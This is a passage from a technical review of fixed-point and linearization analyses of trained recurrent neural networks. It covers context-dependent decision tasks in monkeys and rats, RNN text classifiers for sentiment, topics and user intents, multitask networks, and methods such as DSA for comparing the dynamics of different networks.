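The term with Δs is the mechanism of the trained network. The term with Δi comes from a change in the input itself and has two parts, one for change along the line attractor and one for change at right angles to it. Any network whose line attractor points the same way in both contexts must use some mixture of these three changes.

The two-variable system can use each of them to select motion. In the table, the difference between contexts is the position along the line after a motion pulse in the motion context minus the position after a motion pulse in the colour context.

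| What changes | Motion context | Colour context | Difference at once | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | a = 1, pulse (1, 1) | a = −1, pulse (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input, at right angles to the line | a = 1, pulse (1, 1) | a = 1, pulse (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input, along the line | a = 1, pulse (1, 1) | a = 1, pulse (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

If the part of the input along the line changes with context, movement along the line differs between contexts immediately. With the other two mechanisms, the difference starts at zero and grows gradually.

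Checking whether the input points in the same direction in both contexts, as it seemed to in the monkeys, may not tell those two apart, because a small change of direction can be enough to make the network ignore the input. With a = 10, the selection vector is (1, 10), so a pulse of (1, 0.1) moves the state by 2 and a pulse of (1, −0.1) moves it by 0. The two pulses have the same size and differ in direction by only 11 degrees.

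Pagan and colleagues made the same point with full networks. When they trained 1,000 RNNs on the task, most relied mainly on a change in the selection vector, as Mante's had. They also built networks with any chosen mixture of the three mechanisms, and these performed the task too, with trajectories that looked like the recordings. Because training tends to find one kind of solution even though others also fit the recordings, a trained network's resemblance to the monkeys is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

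### The mechanism can depend on the coordinates

Mante's team linearized the network in terms of x, each unit's activity before the nonlinearity. One can also linearize it in terms of the firing rates r. If D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of the nonlinearity at the fixed point, W the connection matrix and i the input, the two versions are

dx/dt = −x + WDx + i

dr/dt = −r + DWr + Di

The context changes the slopes in D. In the first version, the input is the same in both contexts, so any selection has to appear as a change in the selection vector. In the second version, D also multiplies the input, so a unit whose slope falls from 1 to 0.2 passes on a fifth as much of it. Pagan and colleagues explain that the original analysis could not have detected a change in the input. When they analysed 1,000 networks of their own in terms of firing rates, they still found mostly changes in the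 selection vector, which supports the original account of trained networks.

For a low-rank network, whose connection matrix is the sum of a few outer products of vectors, the choice between the two versions can reverse the conclusion. If W is a single outer product pqᵀ, the selection vector in the first version is Dq, which changes with the context. In the second it is q, which never changes, so the selection must come from the input. The lasting effect is the same in both versions, because (Dq)·i equals q·(Di), but they differ in how much of it we attribute to the dynamics and how much to the input. Experimenters record firing rates, so the second version is more natural to compare with a brain.

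### Rats that differ from one another

To look for these mechanisms in animals, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a similar task with sounds. For 1.3 seconds, a rat heard pulses of tone at an average rate of 40 per second. Each pulse came from the left or right and was high or low in pitch. In one context, the rat had to turn towards the side with more pulses. In the other, it had to turn right if there were more high pulses and left if there were more low ones. Because the pulses were randomly timed, the researchers could estimate the effect of a single pulse.

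The team recorded 3,495 neurons in frontal areas of seven rats. As in the monkeys, irrelevant evidence reached these areas, and the choice axes in the two contexts differed by only 1.6 degrees on average. For each rat and each type of evidence, the team estimated how a pulse moved population activity along the choice axis when it was relevant and when it was not. The difference between the two effects sometimes appeared immediately and sometimes grew gradually. This timing varied between rats, and even between location and pitch in the same rat.

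The mechanism should also affect behaviour. If the difference between contexts takes time to develop, the network can't properly select a pulse that arrives just before the decision. In the table's first two rows, the difference half a time unit after the pulse is only 0.79, compared with 2 in the last row. Rats whose neural difference grew slowly should therefore show a smaller effect of context on how they weight late pulses. As predicted, the neural and behavioural slopes were correlated, at −0.73. The team measured the neural slope from pulses in the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural slope from pulses in the second half, so the correlation does not come from analysing the same pulses twice.

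The result rests on 14 points, two from each rat, and one rat contributed 2,047 neurons while another contributed 54. Location and pitch each gave a similar correlation on their own, but with weaker statistical support (P < 0.1). The data make it unlikely that all the rats shared one mechanism, but they don't show which rats, if any, used Mante's, because the measurement separates only the last row of the table from the other two. The authors acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish a change in the dynamics from a change in the input.

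Researchers also disagree about early filtering. Flesch and colleagues reanalysed the monkey data in 2022 and reported that irrelevant evidence had largely disappeared by the end of the stimulus. According to Pagan and colleagues, the two teams later issued a joint statement that upheld the original analysis. Other experiments have found evidence for early filtering, so the answer may depend on the task or the individual. Some researchers explain the same task with a small circuit that suppresses the irrelevant input inside the network.

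### Two models for the same recordings

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models directly to the monkey recordings instead of comparing them with a network trained on the task. Their models have the form

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

where x is a hidden state with fewer dimensions than there are units, u is the sensory input and a further matrix converts x into firing rates. In one kind of model, A changes with the context and B stays fixed, as in Mante's explanation. In the other kind, B changes and A stays fixed. The fitting procedure learned the inputs from the data and penalized large ones, so that the inputs could not simply supply the whole response.

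The researchers tested the models on conditions left out of the fit, and the two kinds did equally well. Letting both A and B change brought no improvement, while a model in which only the starting state could change did substantially worse. The good models explained 27 per cent of the variance in the responses of individual units. This figure is lower because the responses were unsmoothed and included units that hardly fired. A more flexible model that allowed nonlinear dynamics did little better.

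In the model with changing inputs, the motion input was on average 38 per cent weaker when it was irrelevant than when it was relevant, and the colour input was 22 per cent weaker. Between contexts, the input direction turned by about 33 degrees for signed motion evidence and 25 degrees for signed colour evidence. Mante and colleagues had judged the weakening of irrelevant signals too small to explain behaviour. The fits show that a modest weakening combined with a modest turn is enough, and Soldado-Magraner and colleagues note that attention has effects of similar strength in some sensory areas.

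Both kinds of model also differed from the trained network. They needed 16 to 18 hidden dimensions, although the task has only four variables. The slowest pattern in the model with changing inputs had an eigenvalue of about 0.98, or a time constant of 2.5 seconds, which is long enough to hold a decision. But between 35 and 55 per cent of patterns were also slow, with time constants above 224 milliseconds, compared with 20 to 22 per cent when the researchers fitted the same models to a trained RNN.

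Evidence also built up in two stages. It appeared first along directions in which activity rotated and decayed quickly, then along directions in which activity persisted with little rotation. The later direction was within 18 degrees of Mante's choice axis. The trained RNN didn't show these two stages, so a single line attractor describes the end of the monkeys' decision better than the beginning.

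Aoi, Mante and Pillow had already found several choice dimensions in these recordings in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (2020). The two analyses agree fairly well on the directions, but not on the dynamics. Aoi and colleagues found strong rotation later in the trial, whereas Soldado-Magraner and colleagues place it mainly early in the trial.

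In *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making* (2020), Cohen, DePasquale, Aoi and Pillow trained an RNN to reproduce both the monkeys' choices and their neural responses, with one unit for each recorded neuron. The network preserved both relevant and irrelevant information, and its fixed points formed a grid across the stimulus conditions instead of a single line. Comparing it with Mante's network requires care, because fixed points depend on the input during the search, and Mante's team switched the sensory inputs off. Still, training a network to match the recordings can produce a different arrangement from training it only to do the task.

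### An experiment that could separate the accounts

More recordings averaged in the same way are unlikely to distinguish a change in the dynamics from a change in the input. A direct test would push the prefrontal population in the same way in both contexts and track its activity afterward. In the two-variable system, a push of (0, 1) eventually moves the state to +1 along the line if a = 1 and to −1 if a = −1. If context changes only the sensory input, a stays the same and the push has the same effect in both contexts.

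Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated such pushes in their fitted models, 100 milliseconds after the dots appeared, along each of the first 20 principal components of the recorded activity. In the models with changing dynamics, many pushes grew before they decayed, because these models are strongly non-normal. In the models with changing inputs, the pushes decayed from the start. Models in which both could change fell in between. The difference was consistent over 100 fitted models of each kind. It was much clearer in the full state than along the choice axis alone, so an experimenter would have to record many neurons while changing the firing of many in a chosen pattern.

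Briefly removing the motion or colour signal from the dots would be easier, but the simulations predict only subtle differences. Pagan and colleagues recommend recording large populations simultaneously and estimating the selection vector in each context with a method such as LFADS. They warn, however, that recurrent dynamics faster than the measurement can resolve could be mistaken for a change in the input.

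Finding where in the brain the change occurs would not show whether it alters the effective input, the dynamics or both. Shen, Rungratsameetaweemana and colleagues (2026), in *Anterior lateral motor cortex enables contextual decision-making*, attribute contextual decisions to a reconfiguration of local circuits in that area. But units within an area can alter the effective input as well as the dynamics, as the slopes in D do.

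One could test for a grid by leaving the dots on the screen for longer. On a line attractor, steady evidence, even if weak, should keep moving the state until it reaches one of the ends. If each stimulus has its own fixed point, the state should instead settle at a position that depends on the strength of the motion and colour. Either experiment would have to analyse each animal separately, since averaging over animals with different mechanisms could produce a mixture that none of them uses.

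## Does the method explain networks trained on text or on many tasks?

A network that processes reviews has to handle tens of thousands of words, and nobody specifies beforehand how each word should change its state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied fixed-point analysis to such networks in 2019, and later studies extended it to news topics, star ratings and users' requests. All of these studies examined recurrent networks, which were then common in language technology. The field has since moved to transformers, which do not pass a single state from word to word, so the 2019 and 2020 results are now mainly of historical interest.

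Two common recurrent designs were the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both add gates to the basic RNN. In a simpler gated design, the update-gate RNN, each unit follows

h(t) = g·h(t−1) + (1 − g)·c

Here c is a new value and the gate g is a number between 0 and 1, both computed from the current input and the previous state. When g is close to 1, the unit keeps most of its old activity.

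### Adding up a review

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs, update-gate RNNs and ungated (vanilla) RNNs to judge whether a review is favourable. They used 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from a third collection. With the word input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points for each type of network, which lay along a nearly straight curve. When they started a network from a state it had visited and gave it no words, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The state therefore stays near the line of fixed points while the network reads.

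In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest pattern of activity had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of an average review, which is about 175 words long, the first word still has 84 per cent of its effect with a time constant of 1,000, compared with 17 per cent with a time constant of 100.

With J_inp as the input Jacobian, the left eigenvector l of the slowest pattern gives each word x a score, the part of its immediate displacement J_inp·x that lasts:

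score = lᵀ·J_inp·x

Suppose l is (1, 0.5) and the line runs along the first axis. If "great" displaces the state by (0.2, 0.4), its score is 0.4. If "awful" displaces it by (−0.3, −0.2), its score is −0.4. A neutral word that displaces the state by (0.3, −0.6) has a score of 0, even though it initially moves the state farther than either of the others. Its effect decays, while "great" and "awful" leave the state farther along the line in opposite directions.

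The trained networks worked this way. At every point on the line, favourable and unfavourable words had scores of opposite sign, and neutral words had scores near zero. The right eigenvector pointed along the line, and the line was aligned with the output weights. The team found the same arrangement in nearly every combination of network and dataset. One exception was the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

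The linearized dynamics predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10 per cent of the state's size, but a single word may change the state by less than that. The errors accumulated over many words, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the poor result probably comes from errors in the approximation rather than the limits of linear models. The line attractor explains the network's general strategy, but the linearized equations are too inaccurate to replace the network.

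A much simpler program, the bag-of-words model, also adds up word scores, giving each word a fixed weight and ignoring word order. On the film reviews it scored 88.5 per cent, better than all four types of network. On Yelp it scored 93.4 per cent, while the three gated networks scored between 95.1 and 95.8. The line attractor does not explain the gated networks' advantage of about two percentage points on Yelp.

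### How "not" changes the words after it

In a linear system, the effects of words add up, so "not good" would score the same as "not" plus "good", in either order. The trained networks are more accurate than such a sum, but when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews, a GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 per cent, to near that of a bag-of-words model.

To isolate the effect of context, they first trained networks on an artificial language. Its ordinary words had values between −2 and 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the values of the next four. These networks also had a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, while "extremely" and "not" pushed it off the line into regions where the network responded differently to the next words. The state stayed off the line for about as long as the modifier was supposed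 to apply.

The effects depended on a few transient patterns in the linearized dynamics. After "extremely", removing the state's component along one rapidly decaying pattern eliminated the doubling of the effect of "bad". For "not", a pair of oscillating patterns played the same role.

The researchers didn't know in advance which words in real reviews were modifiers, so they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian. Most had little effect, but "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" had a large one. So did "zero" and "five", which make sense as modifiers because reviewers write "zero stars" and "five stars". The large effects of some other words, such as "poisoning", were harder to explain.

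The states reached after these modifiers lay mostly in a plane away from the line, and two directions accounted for 96 per cent of their variance. Displacements decayed with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. If "good" normally adds 1 and a full displacement by "not" changes this by −2, then "good" adds −1 directly after "not". With a time constant of 4.3 words, it adds about −0.6 when one word comes in between and about 0 when three do. Only a tenth of the displacement remains after ten words with this time constant, although Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe modifier effects as lasting for tens of words.

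The word "not" changes the effective input, whereas Mante's network changed its selection vector. The GRU can use the same line for "good" and "not good" because its response to a word depends on how far the state is from the line.

To test whether the network needs these displacements, the researchers removed them along the three main modifier directions at every step while the GRU read the test reviews. Accuracy fell about as much as it had when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions made almost no difference. As with the two-bit networks of Ceni and colleagues, a plot of the first two principal components would not show these displacements.

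Context also affects the beginning and end of a review. The network's learned starting state lies off the line and acts like the word "extremely", so early words count for more. When the researchers removed this displacement, the GRU misclassified 68 more test reviews, or 0.17 per cent. Late words also count for more, because a word's immediate effect on the output is larger than its lasting effect and takes about 50 steps to settle. When the researchers added 50 blank inputs at the end to let this effect settle, the GRU misclassified another 20 reviews.

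The researchers then built the mechanism into a bag-of-words model. They let 400 modifier words change the weights of the words after them, with an effect that decays over time, and treated the beginning and end of a review separately. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, compared with 95.84 for the GRU. This closes about 90 per cent of the gap, but the model also has several extra weights for each word, which could improve accuracy for other reasons. A version without those weights, with only two added parameters for each modifier (800 in total), reached 94.76 per cent. Closing about half of the gap with so few parameters is good evidence that the mechanism matters.

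### Topics, stars and emotions

A network that chooses between more than two labels has to compare several totals of evidence. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate RNNs on such tasks to find out how many dimensions the networks use.

To classify texts into three news topics, a network needs to keep only two numbers rather than a total for each topic, because the choice depends on the differences between the totals. If a text contains five words about sport, three about business and one about science, the totals (5, 3, 1) lead to the same answer as (4, 2, 0). In general, N mutually exclusive labels require N − 1 numbers.

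The trained networks followed this rule. With three topics, their slow points formed a roughly equilateral triangle with one corner per topic. Most words hardly moved the state, and the rest pushed it towards the corner of the topic they were evidence for. Linearization gave two patterns that lay in the plane of the triangle and lasted about as long as a document. The other patterns decayed within a few words. With four topics, the slow points formed a tetrahedron. In an artificial language with up to ten topics, N − 1 dimensions contained more than 95 per cent of the variance.

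Other kinds of label led to other shapes:

| Labels | What the network has to track | Shape of the slow points |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable or unfavourable | One balance of evidence | Line |
| Three news topics | Two differences | Triangle |
| Four news topics | Three differences | Tetrahedron |
| One to five stars | Sentiment and intensity | Part of a plane |
| Two emotions, each present or absent | Two separate totals | Roughly a square |

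Networks trained to predict star ratings used a second dimension for how strongly a review is worded, although the ratings run along a single scale from bad to good. One "horrible" did not have the same effect as several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. Aitken and colleagues also trained networks on artificial reviews in which words differed only in sentiment. These networks did not reproduce the dynamics found with real reviews, which supports the two-dimensional account.

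The team could also predict the number of dimensions without a network. They counted how often each word occurs in texts with each label, then found the main directions in the resulting table with singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA. The table had about as many important directions as the network had slow ones. The dynamics therefore reflect regularities in the training texts, but the number of dimensions also depends on training. A strong penalty on large weights reduced it, and a weak one could increase it. For the emotions, the team had to balance the number of examples per label before the real data gave the expected result.

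### Recognising what a user wants

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues applied this approach to requests such as "play some music" or "what is the weather". Their first dataset has seven intents, or kinds of request, with about 2,000 examples each. The networks described in the first section needed only four or five dimensions, depending on their type and size, rather than the six expected from the rule for exclusive labels.

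The fixed points did not correspond to the intents either. Starting from more than 25,000 states, the team found 3 to 5 attractors and 4 to 16 saddles in each of the four networks it reports. Yet the final states of the sentences formed seven compact groups, each aligned with the output weights for one intent. If a network with five attractors kept running after the last word, at least two groups would have to end at the same attractor, unless the search missed some. The network therefore seems to classify a sentence by its state right after the last word, before that state has settled. For such short texts, the attractors explain less than they do for the flip-flop network.

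The second dataset contains requests about air travel, about 74 per cent of which concern flights. A GRU with 64 units was correct on 93.7 per cent of the test requests but failed on all six about meals, an intent with only six training examples. To explain such failures, the team measured whether each of 16 intents has final states that form a separate group, and whether the output weights point towards that group.

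Requests about meals failed on both measures. Requests about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct group, but the output weights were poorly aligned with it, and the network recognised only a quarter of these requests. Separating the two problems is useful because they call for different remedies. However, the result for flight numbers comes from only eight test requests, and some intents had even fewer. The two measures also use only the final states and output weights, so they would work equally well for a network without recurrent dynamics.

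### Fifteen tasks in one network

In the text studies, each network learned one task. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained each network on 15 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with animals. The network receives one or two directions on a circle, a signal to wait, and a rule input that specifies the task. It must then respond in the correct direction at the correct time. Some tasks require the same direction as the stimulus ("pro") and others the opposite direction ("anti"). Depending on the task, the network may also have to remember the direction, compare two stimuli, or judge which category they belong to.

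In these tasks, the inputs stay constant during each period of a trial, apart from noise. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which includes the same set of tasks, gives this as the reason fixed-point analysis works well for them. Researchers can search for fixed points in each period separately and follow how they change from one period to the next. In text, the input changes with every word, so fixed points found with zero input describe a situation that rarely occurs during reading. Maheswaranathan and colleagues partly answered this concern by repeating their linearization around the average word, which gave the same results.

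Driscoll and colleagues began with a network trained only to remember a direction and then respond in it. During the memory period, its fixed points formed a ring attractor, which is like a line attractor closed into a loop and can store an angle. The ring lay in output-null directions, so the stored angle did not affect the output, as with preparatory activity in the motor cortex. When the signal to wait ended, the same ring rotated so that the angle affected the output and produced the response.

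To check that the memory and response periods used the same ring, the team changed the input from its memory value to its response value in 20 small steps, searched for fixed points at each step, and found the ring every time. In a network that also learned the anti version of the task, the rule input moved an unstable fixed point during the stimulus period. This sent the state to a different stable point, and both tasks then used the same ring. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared fixed points between tasks, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

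The authors use the term dynamical motif for the dynamics around a set of fixed points that carries out one computation, such as an attractor that holds a memory, a boundary that separates two decisions, or a rotation. In the 15-task networks, tasks that required memory of a direction shared a ring attractor, while two category tasks shared a pair of point attractors that stored only the category. Other tasks, such as the one that required an immediate response in the opposite direction, had their own motifs.

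The evidence for sharing depends on the intermediate inputs, which the network never receives during training. A fixed point counts as shared if it moves smoothly from one task to the other without jumping. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that a different path between the two inputs might connect fixed points that seem separate.

The lesion tests provide more direct evidence. The team grouped units by the task periods in which their activity varied most with the stimulus, then silenced one group at a time. Silencing one group impaired only tasks with a delayed response, and it distorted the fixed points in the response period but not those in the stimulus period. Silencing a group that was active in anti tasks had little effect on the fixed points and trajectories of pro tasks. These effects on the fixed points explain why such lesions impair sets of related tasks, as Yang and colleagues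 had already found.

These groups of units appeared only in networks whose units could not have negative activity. Networks with tanh units, which can have negative activity, organised the tasks similarly but spread each motif over many units. Silencing one group of units at a time could therefore fail to reveal the motifs in a tanh network, even though they exist as directions in its state space.

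After an initial phase of training, networks could also learn new tasks quickly by reconfiguring motifs they already had. For example, a network that has learned to store a direction on a ring can reuse that ring for a new task that requires the same memory. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* follows up on this idea with networks in which a separate signal adjusts the recurrent dynamics. The networks were trained on four of the pro and anti tasks.

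### What made these networks manageable

The Yelp vocabulary contained 90,000 words, but the GRU's behaviour depended mostly on one running total and a few temporary displacements. More words do not add dimensions if they are all evidence for the same few labels, and more tasks may add only a few if they share a memory or a decision. The method therefore scaled well with the number of inputs and tasks, but every network still had only a few variables to track.

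Driscoll and colleagues also knew that list in advance. They trained their networks on tasks made from a few common parts, and the motifs they found match those parts. Even so, a network could have hundreds of other fixed points that belonged to other periods of the tasks. To compare two tasks, the team picked the fixed point closest to where the trajectory ended, which is easier to justify when one knows what the network should compute.

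Longer lists would be much harder to handle. The air-travel network needed nine dimensions to account for 95 per cent of its variance, and the team examined its final states without listing fixed points. As the averaging network illustrated, each added dimension multiplies the number of slow points needed to cover a region. Predicting the next word of an ordinary text may require far more than nine variables, since grammar, topic and earlier statements can all matter. Aitken and colleagues accept that adding up evidence can't by itself solve language modelling or translation, but they expect it to be a useful part of the solution.

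## Do networks trained on the same task arrive at the same dynamics?

Researchers often analyse one trained network and treat it as a model of a brain area that does the same task. This is reasonable if the task largely determines the dynamics, because the brain area should then have similar dynamics even though it learned differently. If many different dynamics can produce the same performance, researchers might have reached a different account of the brain by training another network.

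The answer also affects what we can learn when a network matches neural recordings. If all trained networks share a property, we should expect to find it in the brain too, but finding it there doesn't help us decide which architecture the brain resembles. We need properties that vary between architectures to decide that.

### Fixed points agree more than shapes do

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. The networks covered every combination of four architectures (vanilla, update-gate, GRU and LSTM), two types of unit (tanh and ReLU), three sizes and four penalties on large weights, with 30 random starts for each combination. ReLU is a function that is zero for negative inputs and equal to the input for positive ones. The tasks were the three-bit flip-flop,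 sine-wave generation and a version of Mante's context task in which the network had to output the running total of one of two noisy inputs.

The team compared the geometry of the networks' activity using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method keeps the principal components that contain about 95 per cent of each network's variance, then finds the weighted sums of one network's activity that correlate best with weighted sums of the other's. The distance between two networks is one minus the average correlation. In all three tasks, these distances grouped the networks by architecture and type of unit. They did not reliably reflect what a network had learned. In one example from the context task, a trained tanh network was more similar to two untrained networks than to a trained ReLU network.

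For the flip-flop task, the team also turned each network's fixed points into a graph. They ran the network 100 times from states close to each fixed point, and weighted the arrow from that point to another by the share of runs that ended there. For the one-unit memory with fixed points at −1.915, 0 and 1.915, the rows of the matrix of weights are (1, 0, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, 0, 1). Raising the feedback strength from 2 to 3 moves the outer points to ±2.985 but doesn't change the matrix, so the graph distance between the two versions is zero.

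Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that, by this measure, all four architectures solved the flip-flop task in very similar ways. In the sine-wave task, the fixed points resembled those of Sussillo and Barak's network. In the context task, every architecture produced an approximate line attractor, but the graphs of these lines differed by type of unit. The architectures also integrated the input differently, with vanilla networks using a single slow pattern and gated networks spreading the integration over many.

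The graph comparison works only for networks with equal numbers of fixed points. The team therefore discarded the fewer than 10 per cent of networks that did not have the most common number. Since these networks were the most likely to have a different topology, leaving them out makes the agreement look somewhat stronger than it was. The method also could not compare Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network with three independent one-bit memories, because the trained network has one fewer fixed point.

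### The same accuracy, different behaviour on new inputs

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) reached a different conclusion with other tasks. In one task, a network receives a "ready" pulse, then a "set" pulse 20 to 50 steps later, and must produce its own pulse the same number of steps after the "set" pulse. The team trained 400 vanilla networks of 20 to 50 units on each task and tested them on inputs outside the training range.

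Two networks that reproduced the trained intervals equally well used different methods. In one, the state moved around a loop until the second pulse sent it to a separate part of state space. The other used the same path for both intervals. The first pulse started a countdown from the longest interval, and the second pulse moved the state back to an earlier point on the path. When the countdown ran out before the second pulse arrived, the network responded without it.

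In another task, networks compared the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. Some stored the first pulse at a slow point, and others stored it in a limit cycle. One network that used limit cycles was accurate in training, but its output oscillated when the pulses were larger and the delays longer.

Fixed-point graphs are of little use for tasks that depend on transient activity, so Turner and colleagues made a different kind of graph. They ran each network for long periods with and without task inputs, and merged states that had the same output and the same input-dependent past and future. Four such graphs accounted for 93 per cent of the networks trained to reproduce intervals. Architecture affected which solutions were common. For instance, the most common type among GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks.

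Turner and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because their tasks differed. The 2019 study's tasks required an informative output at every moment, while Turner and colleagues' tasks required one only at the end of a trial. Suppose, for example, that a pulse sets a single unit's activity to b and the activity then decays at rate a, so that the output at time t is b·e^(−at). If the output must equal 1 only at t = 10, then a = 0 with b = 1 works, but so does a = 0.1 with b = 2.72. If the output must equal 1 throughout, only the first solution works.

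Turner and colleagues tested networks on the context task and found only differences of degree, which supports this idea. But requiring an output at every moment does not rule out other solutions. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues removed a network's eight fixed points on the flip-flop task, which has this requirement, with little change in the network's outputs. The conjecture may therefore describe which solutions training usually finds, even if others exist.

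### One rhythm task, three mechanisms

The rhythm-switching networks of Yamaguti and Nakamura also have to produce an output continuously. However, the training measured only how much of the output's power fell within the required frequency band, so the networks were free to choose the size and exact frequency of the oscillation. In 20 networks trained on this task, the researchers found three mechanisms for switching rhythms:

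- Different units become active.
- The average activity of the whole network shifts, which brings the state near an unstable fixed point with a different frequency.
- The units change their timing relative to one another. The output is the average over all units, so two equal oscillations add up if they are in step and cancel if they are half a cycle apart.

The mechanisms can occur together, and networks differed in which one they used for a given pair of rhythms. The correlation between the units' amplitudes in the beta and gamma rhythms ranged from 0.46 to 0.92, so some networks used largely the same units for both rhythms and others had less overlap. Networks with slower units tended to have more overlap, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.048).

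The networks were more consistent in depending on fast units for fast rhythms than in how they moved between rhythms. When the researchers stopped the fastest 10 per cent of units from oscillating, the median network lost essentially all of its beta and gamma power. The fixed-point analysis of the shift in activity covered only one network, so it is unclear whether the others had similar fixed points.

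### Comparing dynamics without matching fixed points

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares networks directly from their recorded activity. It has three steps:

1. Combine each state with the states at several earlier moments into one long vector. The earlier states can supply missing information, just as two successive positions of a pendulum show which way it is moving.
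2. Fit a matrix A that predicts the next vector from the current one.
3. Rotate or reflect one network's matrix until it is as close as possible to the other's. The remaining difference is the distance

d(A₁, A₂) = min_C ‖A₁ − C·A₂·C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

A single matrix can describe nonlinear dynamics if the vector contains suitable functions of the state. Consider the system x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + x₁(t)². The squared term makes it nonlinear, but if we add y = x₁² as a third variable, then y(t+1) = 0.81y(t) and all three equations are linear. Koopman's general theory may require infinitely many such variables, so DSA uses an approximation. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that the number of earlier states it uses needs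 tuning, which can be difficult.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 flip-flop networks with different architectures and types of unit. Comparing the networks' geometry separated them by architecture, whereas the DSA distances were close to zero and hardly reflected architecture. They also tested three models of a decision, one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single attractor. The inputs had been adjusted to make the models' average trajectories almost identical, but DSA still distinguished the models using noisy individual trials, because the noise shows how each system responds to small disturbances.

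A DSA distance is still hard to interpret on its own. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) compare it with topological conjugacy, a standard definition of equivalent dynamics. Two systems f and g are conjugate if a continuous, reversible relabelling h of the states satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), so that taking a step and then relabelling gives the same state as relabelling and then taking a step.

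The maps x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) and x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) are conjugate. Raising the size of x to the power 69 and keeping its sign turns the first map into the second, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Their one-entry matrices still differ by 0.49. The matrices for 0.99 and 1.01 differ by only 0.02, but those maps can't be conjugate, because x decays to zero under the first and grows without limit under the second. Two systems can therefore be equivalent at a large distance or inequivalent at a small one. Even a distance of zero does not prove equivalence, since Godara and colleagues point to known systems that are not conjugate but that DSA could not distinguish even with exact, infinite-dimensional operators.

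The first pair also shows why a researcher might not want to rely on conjugacy alone. A stored value decays to zero under both maps, but slowly under the first and quickly under the second. For a task with a delay, this difference in speed matters more than the shared endpoint.

Godara and colleagues propose an alternative that allows only alignments produced by a relabelling of states. In tests on simple one-variable maps, it correctly identified conjugate systems that DSA classified as different. But the researchers gave it a family of possible relabellings that included the correct one, and nobody knows which family to use for two trained networks.

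DSA can also make two systems appear to have different dynamics when only their inputs differ. Suppose two units both follow x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t). The first unit's input is unrelated to its state, while the second's is −0.4x(t) plus random variation. A fit that ignores the input gives 0.9 for the first unit and 0.5 for the second. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by fitting one matrix for the effect of the state and another for the effect of the input, so that each can be compared across systems separately.

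They tested whether the method could group 20-variable systems by their internal dynamics despite different inputs, when only two of the variables were observed. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, plain DSA scored 0.6 in an example run. Adding the input to the fit raised the score to 0.68, and a method that also accounts for the unobserved variables raised it to 0.94. The method needs measurements of the input or a close enough proxy. When they applied it to networks trained by reinforcement learning, the high-performing networks were dynamically similar to one another, while the low-performing ones were more diverse.

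### When networks are likely to agree

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what makes solutions vary more or less between networks trained on the same task. They trained 3,400 vanilla networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses, and tracking position from speed and direction. They compared the networks' dynamics with DSA, and compared their weights after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or delay and measured how much the error varied between networks.

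| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Low-rank or sparse weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The researchers made tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, lengthening the delay, or requiring the network to report the size of a difference as well as its sign. Each change reduced the number of dynamics that could solve the task. Turner and colleagues also cite a study of two-unit GRUs in which changing the statistics of the training inputs led to solutions with different topologies.

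Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal activity, rather than leaving the network to rely on its random initial responses. Larger networks normally show less feature learning, which can make their dynamics less alike, so the result for size holds only because Huang and colleagues kept feature learning constant. Stronger feature learning made the dynamics more alike but the errors on longer trials more varied, possibly because the networks fitted the training trials too closely. Similar dynamics on trained inputs therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour on other inputs. Two networks that fail in different ways also count as alike on the behavioural measure if their errors are equally large, so some differences may go undetected.

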